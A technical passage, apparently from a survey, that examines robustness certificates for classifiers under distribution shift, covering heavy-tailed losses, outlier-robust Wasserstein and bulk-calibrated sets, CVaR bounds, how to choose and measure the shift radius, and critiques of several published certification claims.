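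With several features, one extreme value can shrink the others almost to zero when the input is clipped to a ball. For example, clipping (1,000,000, 3) to a ball of radius 100 gives roughly (100, 0.0003). Clipping each feature separately avoids this, and the proof still works because it holds for any closed convex set. Separate clipping is also the right choice when distance is measured by the largest change in any one coordinate, because scaling can increase that distance. The points (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) are 0.1 apart, but scaling the second so that its largest coordinate is 1 gives (1, 0.82), which is 0.18 from the first.

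Clipping also changes which expected loss the certificate bounds. For the earlier hinge loss of 1 + x, clipping payments at 20 lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3.55. With a million payments, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of the clipped loss by 0.026 at 95% confidence, but it does not bound the 0.45 that clipping removes.

### Estimating an uncapped mean

Engineers who need the uncapped loss can still cap the observed losses, provided that they add back what the cap removes. This is the truncated mean. For a non-negative loss and a cap B chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

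E_P[ℓ] ≤ average of min(ℓᵢ, B) + √(2V·log(1/δ)/N) + E_P[max(0, ℓ − B)]

V is the mean square of the capped loss under P. The square-root term allows for a sample average that is too low, the last term is the part of the mean above the cap, and both terms depend on the unknown tail.

Suppose the loss is the payment x itself, its true mean is 3, and the sample has a million examples. If engineers know that the share of payments above t is at most t^(−1.5), a cap of 8,000 requires allowances of 0.046 for sampling error and 0.022 for the loss above the cap, at 95% confidence. If they know only that E[x^1.25] is at most 6, which is its true value, the best cap requires a total allowance of 0.74, more than ten times as much. The ordinary sample mean is never below the capped mean, so adding the same allowances to it also gives a valid certificate. Capping makes the certificate tighter only when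 the sample contains losses above the cap.

Van Parys and Zwart study the opposite problem, estimating the mean of a non-negative reward when overestimating is the dangerous error. They require the probability of overestimating to fall like e^(−λ), where λ may grow with N, but more slowly. They then ask how often each estimate is too low by a fixed amount.

| Estimate of the mean reward | Probability of overestimating | Probability of being far too low | What must be known |
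|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean minus a fixed allowance | Falls polynomially | Falls exponentially | Nothing further |
| Truncated mean minus an allowance | At most e^(−λ) | Falls exponentially | A numerical bound on a moment of order above 1 |
| Sample mean minus √(2λ/N) sample standard deviations | About e^(−λ) | Can fall only polynomially | That the variance is finite |
| Worst case over a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball | About e^(−λ) | Falls exponentially | Nothing further |

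The third estimate is too sensitive to outliers. A single huge reward that raises the sample mean by 1 also raises the sample standard deviation by about √N, so with λ = 3 the estimate falls by about 1.4.

The KL estimate is the lowest mean among distributions Q on the non-negative numbers with KL(P_N‖Q) ≤ λ/N. Its dual formula is

max over c ≥ 0 of { e^(−λ/N)·exp( average of log(c + rewardᵢ) ) − c }

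Each reward enters the estimate through a logarithm, so one very large reward has a limited effect. For every distribution of non-negative rewards and every λ above 1, the probability of overestimating is at most (e·λ·log N + e²)·e^(−λ). Van Parys and Zwart also prove that essentially no estimate with this guarantee can be less cautious. On power-law rewards, any other estimate with the same guarantee for all distributions is almost never higher than a KL estimate with a slightly smaller radius.

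This result covers accuracy, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, but not an uncapped classification loss, because the corresponding upper limit on that loss is infinite. For a measured error rate of 3.16% on 10,000 test examples, the finite-sample bound gives an upper limit of 3.93% at 95% confidence, compared with 4.38% from Hoeffding's inequality. This improvement comes from the low error rate and is unrelated to the tails of the inputs.

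### Outliers in the data

Some extreme values are mistakes, such as an amount entered in cents instead of dollars. A trimmed mean limits their effect by dropping a fixed share of the largest and smallest values. A median-of-means estimate divides the examples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few bad examples affect only a few blocks. Without outliers, the median-of-means error is of order σ·√(log(1/δ)/N) for any loss with standard deviation σ, even if the tail is a power law.

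Fang and colleagues use median-of-means in one version of their method and report an N^(−1/2) rate even when a fixed share s of the examples are outliers. The proposition they cite doesn't support that rate, because it covers only failure probabilities δ below exp(−(1 − 2s)²N/8). This makes log(1/δ) grow in proportion to N, so the error bound never falls below about 3.3σ.

No estimate could achieve that rate. Suppose 1% of the recorded losses are 10 and the rest are 0. The mean is 0.1 if the large losses are genuine and 0 if they are mistakes. The sample is the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them, however many examples there are.

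*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) allows for both small perturbations and outliers. It defines the distance between two distributions as the smallest Wasserstein distance that can be reached by replacing up to a share s of one of them. The uncertainty set contains every distribution that is within r of the recorded data by this distance and whose variance in every direction is below a limit. Without that limit, the worst-case expected hinge loss would be infinite, as it is over a total variation ball.

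If the clean distribution lies in the set, the worst-case risk is a certificate for it. Nietert and colleagues' main theorem bounds something else, namely how much worse the trained model does on clean data than the best available model. For W_1 and a variance limit of 1, this excess risk is at most of order

L·(r + √(d·s))

where d is the number of dimensions and L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. They also construct a family of losses for which no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the features, k replaces d.

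The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales than for the bound's numerical values. With ten features and 1% outliers, √(d·s) is 0.32, but the paper's explicit constants raise the outlier term to 3.65·L. The variance limit also excludes the Pareto payments with index 1.5. Engineers must know r and either the share of outliers or the spread of the clean data, at least roughly. If they know neither the share nor the spread, no method can separate outliers from clean data.

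The dual formula averages over the share 1 − s of the data with the highest penalised losses, rather than over all the data, so the remaining examples lose their influence. A distant outlier usually falls outside that share, because the adversary incurs a penalty for leaving it far from the centre of the data and another for moving it back.

In the main experiments, Nietert and colleagues fitted linear regressions to at most 100 synthetic examples, 10% of them corrupted. Their method had low excess risk when the assumed share of outliers was at least the true share, while the excess risk of the standard Wasserstein method grows without limit as the corruption gets larger. They also trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss after multiplying 10% of the inputs by −100 and keeping the labels. Their method again did better, but by a smaller margin, because this corruption can't make the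 standard method's excess risk grow without limit.

### A calibrated bulk

In the model of contamination that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a share 1 − s of the shifted distribution follows P and the rest can be anything. For an unbounded loss the worst-case risk is then infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, confine the adversary to a bounded region, the bulk, which they learn from data. Within the bulk,

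worst-case risk = (1 − s)·(mean loss in the bulk) + s·(largest loss in the bulk)

Part of the data determines the shape of the bulk, for example an ellipsoid around the mean. A further m examples determine its size, so that it holds at least a share 1 − g of the source with confidence 1 − δ. The bound g on the share outside must be at least √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), which is 1.36% for m = 10,000 and 95% confidence. The recommended size leaves about ten examples outside. For the Pareto payments, this puts the boundary near 100, where the true share outside is only 0.1%.

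A certificate for the whole distribution also needs a term for losses outside the bulk. Chen and colleagues bound this term with Hölder's inequality:

(E_Q[ℓ^a])^(1/a) · (share of Q outside the bulk)^(1 − 1/a)

Here a is greater than 1. For the hinge loss 1 + x and no shift, the bound is about 2 even with a well-chosen a, although payments above 100 contribute only 0.3 to the true mean of 4. After a shift, engineers don't know the moment or the share outside. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the theorem as a structural decomposition when no deployment data are available.

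Their first experiment is an inventory problem with five products whose demand follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. When they added demand spikes to 10% or 20% of the test data, their method gave the best trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost. Without spikes, large values of s made the method too conservative. Their method ran in 1.3 seconds, compared with 23.5 seconds for the method of Nietert and colleagues.

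The second experiment trains linear models of California house prices on the eastern half of the data and tests them on the western 20%. The paper's method had a mean absolute error of about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary training. Its worst 2% of errors averaged $239,000, compared with $265,000 for the Wasserstein method.

The third experiment used a linear classifier to label online comments from the CivilComments dataset. Chen and colleagues combined their set with group training, which guards against changes in the proportions of 16 groups defined by identity and label.

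| Training method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| χ² divergence | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group, on the bulk only | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Group with bulk-calibrated set | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Removing the comments outside the bulk made almost no difference by itself, so the improvement comes from the added worst-case term. Even so, 51.6% accuracy on a two-way task is close to guessing, and these accuracies are measured rather than certified.

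### Sets matched to the loss

Fang and colleagues define how close two distributions are by their effect on the loss, a measure they call a targeted integral probability metric. Their set contains every distribution whose mean squared input length is at most a fixed limit and whose expected loss, for every model that training could choose, exceeds the measured loss by at most ε. Even large changes stay inside the set if they meet both conditions.

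ε is chosen by first bounding the sampling error for one model and then using a finite grid to extend the bound to all models. With a sub-Weibull tail like exp(−√x), the N^(−1/2) rate holds for failure probabilities down to roughly exp(−c·N^(1/3)) for some constant c. The rate doesn't depend on the input dimension, but the grid adds a factor of about √(k·log N) for k weights. For a linear classifier with 784 weights and a million examples, ε is of the order of 0.08 times the scale of the loss, before constants.

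The set accounts for sampling error but does little to address distribution shift. Since ε already limits the rise in expected loss, assuming that Q lies in the set means assuming what a certificate is supposed to prove. Engineers could enlarge ε by L·r to cover a W_1 shift of r, but this only reproduces the Lipschitz certificate. The theory also requires piecewise linear losses whose coefficients are linear in the model's weights, which includes the hinge loss of a linear classifier but excludes the loss of a deep network.

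### Bounds on conditional value-at-risk

If the worst cases are the concern, a certificate can bound their average directly. The conditional value-at-risk over the worst share β is

min over θ of { θ + E_P[max(0, ℓ − θ)]/β }

Every θ gives a valid upper bound, so engineers can choose θ on separate data and then apply the truncated-mean bound to max(0, ℓ − θ). For the Pareto payments and β = 1%, the true value is 65. With a million examples, dividing the earlier total allowance of 0.068 by β gives an allowance of at most 6.8.

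In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) derive learning guarantees that require only a finite moment of some order a between 1 and 2. The best possible error with N examples is of order (1/β)·N^(−(a−1)/a), ignoring logarithmic factors and model complexity. With a = 1.4, halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples.

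Several of the paper's formulas need care. Under one theorem, the plain sample estimate rarely exceeds the true value by much, which conflicts with the polynomial probabilities in Van Parys and Zwart. For 1,000 Pareto payments, a = 1.4 and a permitted failure probability of one in a million, the theorem allows an excess of 4.1/β. A single payment above about 4,400 breaks this limit, and roughly 0.3% of samples contain one. This error is on the safe side for a certificate. The factor 1/(1 − β) in the bound for Wasserstein shifts is a more dangerous mistake. It should be 1/β, as in the earlier formula for a W_1 ball.

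Mulumudi and colleagues also bound the effect of a total variation shift of size t, assuming the same moment limit holds before and after the shift. With finite second moments, this bound is tighter than the one implied by the moment limit alone only if t is less than β/8, which is about 0.6% for the worst 5% of cases (β = 0.05).

Heavy tails can also make the choice of model unstable. In one construction, one of two models is strictly better, but changing a single observation can reverse which one looks better on the sample. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only polynomially with N. This instability does not affect a certificate for a model fixed in advance.

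### Tests on classifiers

| Repair | What engineers must still know | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| KL estimate of the mean (Van Parys and Zwart) | That the reward is non-negative | Theory only |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein set (Nietert and colleagues) | Size of the small moves, and the share of outliers or the spread of clean data | Regression, and synthetic data for linear classifiers |
| Bulk-calibrated set (Chen and colleagues) | Amount of contamination and a moment of the loss after the shift | Inventory, house prices, and comments for a linear classifier |
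| Targeted metric (Fang and colleagues) | A limit on the mean squared input length and on the tail of the loss | Inventory and regression |
| Conditional value-at-risk bounds (Mulumudi and colleagues) | A bound on a moment of order above 1 | Theory only |

The comments are the only real classification data in these experiments, and text of limited length has no heavy tail. The synthetic classification inputs were Gaussian before the corruption. None of the experiments gives a certified error rate for a classifier on heavy-tailed inputs.

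### Does this discard the cases that matter?

These methods clip, trim or set aside extreme cases, but safety claims are often about exactly those cases. Payments above 100 make up 0.1% of the Pareto payments but account for 10% of the money. A fraud detector could miss all the fraud among them and still have a very low error rate.

A classifier that clips its inputs still labels every payment, and a mistake on a payment of a million still counts as a mistake. The certificate understates the importance of that mistake only because an error rate gives every mistake the same weight. To certify a claim about money lost, engineers have to use a loss that grows with the amount, which requires a bound on the tail.

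Engineers can also send every input outside the ball to a human reviewer and certify an upper bound on the share of such inputs. For payments, the share above 100 after a W_1 shift of r is at most the source's share above 50 plus r/50, because a payment of 50 or less must move by more than 50 to exceed 100. With r = 0.3, as for a 10% rise in prices, the bound is 0.28% + 0.6%, or about 0.9%. The certificate then covers the classifier's mistakes on the remaining payments, and the reviewers' error rate needs separate evidence. This seems the best option when reviewers can handle the volume, because it needs no assumption about how large the extreme payments are.

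The objection is strongest against methods that treat extreme examples as mistakes. The example with 1% of losses at 10 shows that we can't tell from the data whether they are. The decision has to be based on how the records were made, for instance on an audit of the largest ones. If those records are genuine, a method that reduces their influence will underestimate the risk. A bulk-calibrated set has a similar weakness if engineers report only the worst case inside the bulk, because they leave out the term for the extremes.

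## The size of the shift and the claims a certificate supports

Even with the repairs for heavy tails, someone still has to choose the radius r by judgement. A certificate covers a shifted distribution Q only if Q lies within r of the centre, and the proof can't establish that it does. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states this condition for its robust policy, which is protected "whenever the true test distribution belongs to" the uncertainty set.

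### Choosing a radius

Neither cross-validation on source data nor a radius calculated from the sample size gives any information about Q. For example, the ball in *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) is meant to contain the distribution that generated the sample of returns, but next year's returns may follow a different distribution.

Engineers with data from several hospitals or years can measure each one's distance from the source and use the largest as r. Suppose the next hospital is exchangeable with k past ones, meaning that every ordering of the k + 1 distances is equally likely. Its distance then exceeds the largest past distance with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Engineers need 19 past hospitals to guarantee 95% coverage, and five guarantee only 83%. A hospital with a type of scanner that none of the others had would break the assumption.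 *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* uses a related method, split-conformal calibration, to correct a radius predicted by a model. The ball need not be centred on the sample distribution, as long as it contains the unknown distribution with the stated probability.

Paired measurements are better evidence when engineers can get them. If a hospital images the same patients on its old and new scanners, the pairs form a coupling that keeps every label fixed, so the expected distance between paired images is at least the W_1 distance between the two distributions. Each distance is a single number, so the sampling error of their average shrinks like 1/√n for n pairs, however many pixels the images have. Patients move between scans, but this makes r too large rather than too small. The method also works for changes in compression or calibration, which engineers can apply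 to stored images, but not for changes in the patient population.

Another option is to work backwards from the lowest acceptable accuracy. For a smoothed classifier with 80% accuracy and noise of σ = 0.25, a minimum of 70% corresponds to a W_1 radius of 0.063. Someone must still argue that the shift will stay below that radius, and small differences in the radius can matter a lot. In one test in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a verifier certified 76 of 100 images against a shear of 0.1 but only 4 against a shear of 0.2. The verifier had 20 minutes per image, so some of the failures may be timeouts.

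### Estimating a distance from samples

Without pairs, engineers have one sample from P and a separate one from Q. The plug-in estimate is the Wasserstein distance between these two samples, and in high dimensions it can be far too large.

Suppose both samples contain 1,000 points from the same standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the true distance is zero. Two random points are about √(2·3,072) ≈ 78 apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 points is typically more than 75 away, so the estimate is above 75. Shifting one of the distributions by 10 raises the estimate by less than 1. Real images vary in fewer independent ways, so this error should be smaller for them.

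On average, the plug-in estimate is at least as large as the true distance, so it is a cautious choice for r, but it often makes the certificate vacuous. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, develop a debiased estimator and prove bounds on its error. They use entropic transport, which adds a penalty to the transport objective so that the best coupling is unique. *Seq-to-Final* (2024) uses a simpler correction, dividing the W_2 distance between two time periods by the distance between training and test images from the final period. The ratio helps to compare periods, but it can't serve as r because it doesn't have the units of a distance.

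Computing time is another obstacle. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, notes that the time needed to compute the Wasserstein distance exactly grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times as many images take a thousand times as long. It suggests approximations such as the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional distances along random directions. Projecting points onto a line never moves them farther apart, so the sliced distance can't exceed the full one. It would be unsafe to use as r because it can understate the shift. If every CIFAR-10 image moves by the same vector, the sliced W_1 distance is about 1/70 of the full distance. Distances computed after principal component analysis, as in *Seq-to-Final*, are also lower bounds on the distance between the original images.

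Lower bounds are still useful because they can prove that Q lies outside the ball. The simplest lower bound on W_1 is the distance between the average images under P and Q. To bound the Hellinger distance, engineers can train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it is right 95% of the time on a balanced mixture of new examples, the total variation distance is at least 0.9 and the Hellinger distance at least 0.75.

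### When the radius makes a certificate vacuous

For a loss capped at 1, the Lipschitz certificate becomes vacuous at

r = (1 − measured loss − sampling error)/L

For the ramp loss with margin m, let d again be the distance from an input to the nearest mistake. Without sampling error, the certificate becomes vacuous at

r = m·(1 − E[ramp_m]) = E[min(d, m)]

As m grows, this approaches the average of d. Researchers who certify inputs one at a time often publish the average certified radius, a lower bound on that average that counts misclassified inputs as zero. If labels are fixed, the average certified radius is also the W_1 radius at which their results stop giving a distributional guarantee.

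The table applies these formulas. The first three rows use an assumed total of 0.15 for the measured loss plus the sampling error. The constants in the second and third rows are the smallest and largest bounds listed in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, and the calculation assumes the loss has the same constant as the network.

| Certificate | Distance | Vacuous from |
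|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, L = 5 | W_1 | 0.17 |
| Lipschitz, L = 13.08 | W_1 | 0.065 |
| Lipschitz, L = 195,633 | W_1 | 0.000004 |
| Ramp loss, from LipNeXt's published CIFAR-10 scores | W_1 | 0.29 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 and 80% accuracy | W_1 | 0.64 |
| Hellinger, 16% error rate | Hellinger | 0.77 |

The LipNeXt value uses only the three certified distances in the earlier table, so the full set of scores might give a somewhat larger value. A W_1 shift of 0.29 is about the same size as brightening every CIFAR-10 image by 1.3 levels out of 255.

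Real datasets can easily be farther apart than that. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images, although they show different objects. The average red, green and blue values commonly used to normalise them are (0.491, 0.482, 0.447) for CIFAR-10 and (0.507, 0.487, 0.441) for CIFAR-100. The difference between these averages alone puts the two datasets at least 0.55 apart in W_1, almost twice the LipNeXt radius.

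The same calculation applies to scans from two hospitals. If the scans are greyscale, have 224 × 224 pixels and differ in average brightness by 2% of the full range, the W_1 distance is at least 0.02·224 ≈ 4.5. Normalising the brightness would remove this part of the shift, but the certificate must then cover the normalised images.

Monitoring systems already compute distances for medical data. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) gives formulas for Wasserstein distance on continuous variables and Hellinger distance on categories. A hospital could use one of these distances as r only if the certificate used the same variables and scale.

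### Norms, units and features

A radius is meaningful only with its norm. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image 0.031 if distance is the largest change in any one value, but 1.74 in Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance also depends on resolution, so the same change to every value moves a 224 × 224 colour image seven times as far as a 32 × 32 one. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) treats the order p and the underlying norm as controls on what the distance measures.

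For tabular data, the choice of units can decide whether a certificate is useful. Suppose a linear classifier for loan applications gives age a weight of 0.1 per year and income a weight of 0.00002 per dollar. After the shift, every applicant is two years older and earns $500 more.

| Unit of income | L for the hinge loss | Size of the shift | L·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.100 | 500 | 50 |
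| Thousands of dollars | 0.102 | 2.06 | 0.21 |

Both rows use the same classifier, applicants and shift. The score changes by exactly 0.21, so the second bound is as small as possible and the first is over two hundred times too large. With income in dollars, the distance depends almost entirely on income, while L depends almost entirely on age.

The usual remedy, dividing each column by its standard deviation, is unreliable for heavy tails. The sample standard deviation of the earlier Pareto payments grows roughly like N^(1/6), so with a million payments instead of a thousand, one standardised unit is about three times as many dollars. The same nominal r then covers a shift about three times as large. Scaling by the distance between two quantiles, such as the quartiles, avoids this.

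Engineers can also measure the shift in learned features, the values inside a network after some of its layers. The certificate then needs only the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers, and the coupling proof works as before. A distance between features can serve as r only if the features come from the classifier itself, because its output may not be a function of another network's features. It is also hard to tell which images a feature-space radius covers, since a small change in pixels can change the features a lot.

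Chen and Xia's theory treats raw inputs and learned features in the same way. Their bound on the error under Q has separate terms for inputs and labels:

error under P + L_x·(distance between inputs) + L_y·(label difference between matched inputs)

L_x and L_y limit how fast the loss changes with the input and the label. The third term measures how much the label distributions differ between inputs that the best coupling matches. This term accounts for the earlier counterexample, in which a classifier always answers "positive" and the proportions of positive and negative labels swap from 99% and 1% to 1% and 99%. The coupling matches 98% of the mass to inputs with the opposite label, so the bound is 1% + 0 + 98% = 99%, which is the actual error rate after the swap.

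To estimate the third term, engineers need labelled examples from Q, and with those they could measure the classifier's error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a loss of accuracy than for predicting it. Its constants can also be large. For cross-entropy with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the loss can change by up to 100 per unit of change in the prediction.

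A shift that is easy to detect is not always harmful. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) compared six sets of heart-ultrasound images and tried to predict how much worse a network outlines the left ventricle on images from another dataset. The most informative measure of distance depended on the features they used. Masking the background and cropping every image to the scanned area greatly improved several of the worst cases. Much of the apparent shift therefore came from framing, so engineers should standardise the framing before they measure r. Normalising brightness and contrast hardly changed how easily the datasets could be told apart.

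### Does robustness carry over to natural shifts?

In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes usually brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. In tests on WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with natural shifts, including tumour slides from different hospitals, training methods designed for such shifts rarely did better than ordinary training. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy is about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ObjectNet varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

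More recent experiments show larger benefits, but mostly for artificial corruptions. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five datasets of small medical images, with and without adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel. They then tested the networks on images altered by noise, blur, compression and contrast changes. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, for two of the datasets.

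| Dataset | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: adversarial | Corrupted: ordinary training | Corrupted: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training gave the best accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. The gains are substantial, but they were measured on computer-altered versions of the original test images. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that independently collected data would be a useful further test, and that training on altered images might shrink the gap.

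*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested adversarial training on five detectors of manipulated faces, using two datasets. Adversarial training had limited effect when the dataset changed, and it sometimes made detectors more vulnerable to attack when conditions differed most from those in training.

*CTBENCH* (2024) compared certified and adversarial training on corrupted handwritten digits. Certified training sometimes helped with corruptions that ordinary training handled badly, but the networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the most accurate on corrupted digits. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024), both accuracy and the average certified radius fell sharply on coloured digits when the link between colour and label changed. Each certificate computed for a new image is still valid, but the average radius measured on the source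 data does not hold for the shifted data.

Chance in training also affects how many inputs can be certified. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 test images that a verifier could certify to a distance of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to detect frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

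Le and Cao also compared the networks' results on the first 50 images with their results on the other 50. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311, even without a shift. They conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are smaller than this variation. This conclusion is less convincing than their measurements, because they trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and methods that train for certification may vary less. In any case, a certificate for one network doesn't cover the network engineers get when they retrain it.

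The "real-world distribution shift" task in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) uses a generative model to shear MNIST digits. A proof covers the images that this model can produce within the chosen radius, and their distortions may not match those of a real scanner or camera.

Distance may still be a useful warning sign. On generated variants of CIFAR-10, *Control+Shift* (2024) found that accuracy fell mostly linearly with distance to the nearest training image. This relationship holds on average and does not give an upper bound on the loss of accuracy. Also, two images with very different pixel values can show similar objects.

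### Three published claims

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) audits fairness by bounding a gap such as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The ball is centred on the sample distribution, and inputs may move while labels and group membership stay fixed. The adversary uses its budget much as in the ten-point example, except that each person's weight depends on the size of their group. Small groups make the bound larger. Under W_∞, if 1% of people are close enough to the decision boundary to cross it and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the simplified bound rises by 20 percentage points.

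The abstract claims finite-sample guarantees and stable assessments under distribution shift. But the main theorem proves only that, for a large enough sample, the worst-case gap around the sample is at least the gap under the source P. This covers sampling error but not any shift away from P. Another result uses a larger ball around P, but it sets an upper limit on how cautious the audit can be, and a certificate for shifted data needs a lower limit. The proof relies on Le and Malick's theory, which does include guarantees for shifts, so a stronger theorem may be possible.

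In each of 10,000 runs of their main experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 loan applicants from the HELOC dataset, trained a support vector machine and computed the worst-case gap over a W_2 ball of radius 0.01. This was usually larger than the gap on the full dataset, which they treated as the true gap. Since the samples came from that same dataset, the experiment didn't test a shift.

The sample was also far too small for the theorem, which requires N > α²/r². By the paper's formula, α is at least about 80 for any class that includes two classifiers that give clearly different answers for some input, so with r = 0.01 the theorem requires at least about 64 million examples. The experiment therefore supports using the audit as a cautious estimate for new samples from the same source, but does not certify that estimate.

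**Changes of colour and brightness.** Kumar and colleagues claim guaranteed accuracy under natural shifts of CIFAR-10 images. Their theorem covers shifts within a ball around the source distribution, provided the labels stay fixed. They plot the guarantee over a range of radii but don't measure how far real cameras or lighting conditions shift the transformation parameters. They list weather patterns and facial expressions among the harder cases for future work.

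They also compare the certified accuracy with the accuracy of unprotected networks under random shifts, reasoning that natural changes are not adversarial. This is a hard test for the certificate because it has to cover the worst shift of the same size, but the certified accuracy was still often higher.

**ImageNet classifiers.** *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* proves a bound over a Hellinger ball around the source, with 99% confidence and a term for sampling error. If only the class proportions change, engineers can compute the radius directly from the old and new proportions:

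H = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

Here p and q list the class proportions, and the square roots apply to each entry. The check on coloured MNIST also used a known distance, because Weber and colleagues mixed the two datasets themselves.

The ImageNet result bounds accuracy at a given Hellinger distance, but it doesn't show which real photographs lie that close, because no shift was measured. The earlier test with a second classifier suggests that few may be that close. If such a classifier can distinguish new photographs from ImageNet's with 95% accuracy, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.75. At that distance, the certificate for a network with a 16% error rate guarantees only that its error is at most 99.8%.

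### Certificates as evidence for regulators

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't prescribe distributional certificates as evidence. The technical standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select and use formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. Neither text settles whether an assessor would accept a Wasserstein certificate. The certificate includes a proof about the network, but it also depends on a sample and a forecast of how far the data will shift. An assessor would need separate evidence for the forecast, such as paired scans.

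### Facts to report with a certificate

A reader needs the facts in the first column to judge a claim. The other columns give them for the three case studies.

| Fact | Ehyaei and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Sample of 1,000 | Source distribution | Source distribution |
| Distance | W_2 on inputs; labels and groups fixed | W_1 on transformation parameters; labels fixed | Hellinger, on inputs and labels together |
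| Radius | 0.01 | A range | A range |
| Loss | Gap between groups | Error rate with added noise | Any bounded loss |
| Tail assumption | Bounded inputs | None | None on inputs |
| Confidence | Theorem needs far more data | 99.9%, if the samples are independent | 99% |
| Not covered | Shifts away from the source | Changes outside the transformation | Evidence that a real shift lies in the ball |

A paper that reports a certificate should specify the norm used in its distance, the scaling of every feature and the penalty for changing a label. It should also point out any omitted terms, such as the sampling error left out of the certificates that Sinha and colleagues plot. For heavy-tailed data, it should report whether the distance to plausible shifts is finite, because a change in the tail index can make it infinite.

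LipNeXt's published scores give an example of a complete claim. At a W_1 radius of 0.01, the ramp bound was 25.4% before sampling error. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 independent test images, and for a choice among three margins, adds 1.4 points. So, with 95% confidence, the network's error rate is at most 26.8% on every distribution within a W_1 distance of 0.01 of the CIFAR-10 source. Distances between images are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and labels are fixed. The claim needs no tail assumption, but it requires that the test set was not used to choose the network. Brightening every image by one level out of 255 would shift the distribution by more than 0.01, so the claim would not cover it.
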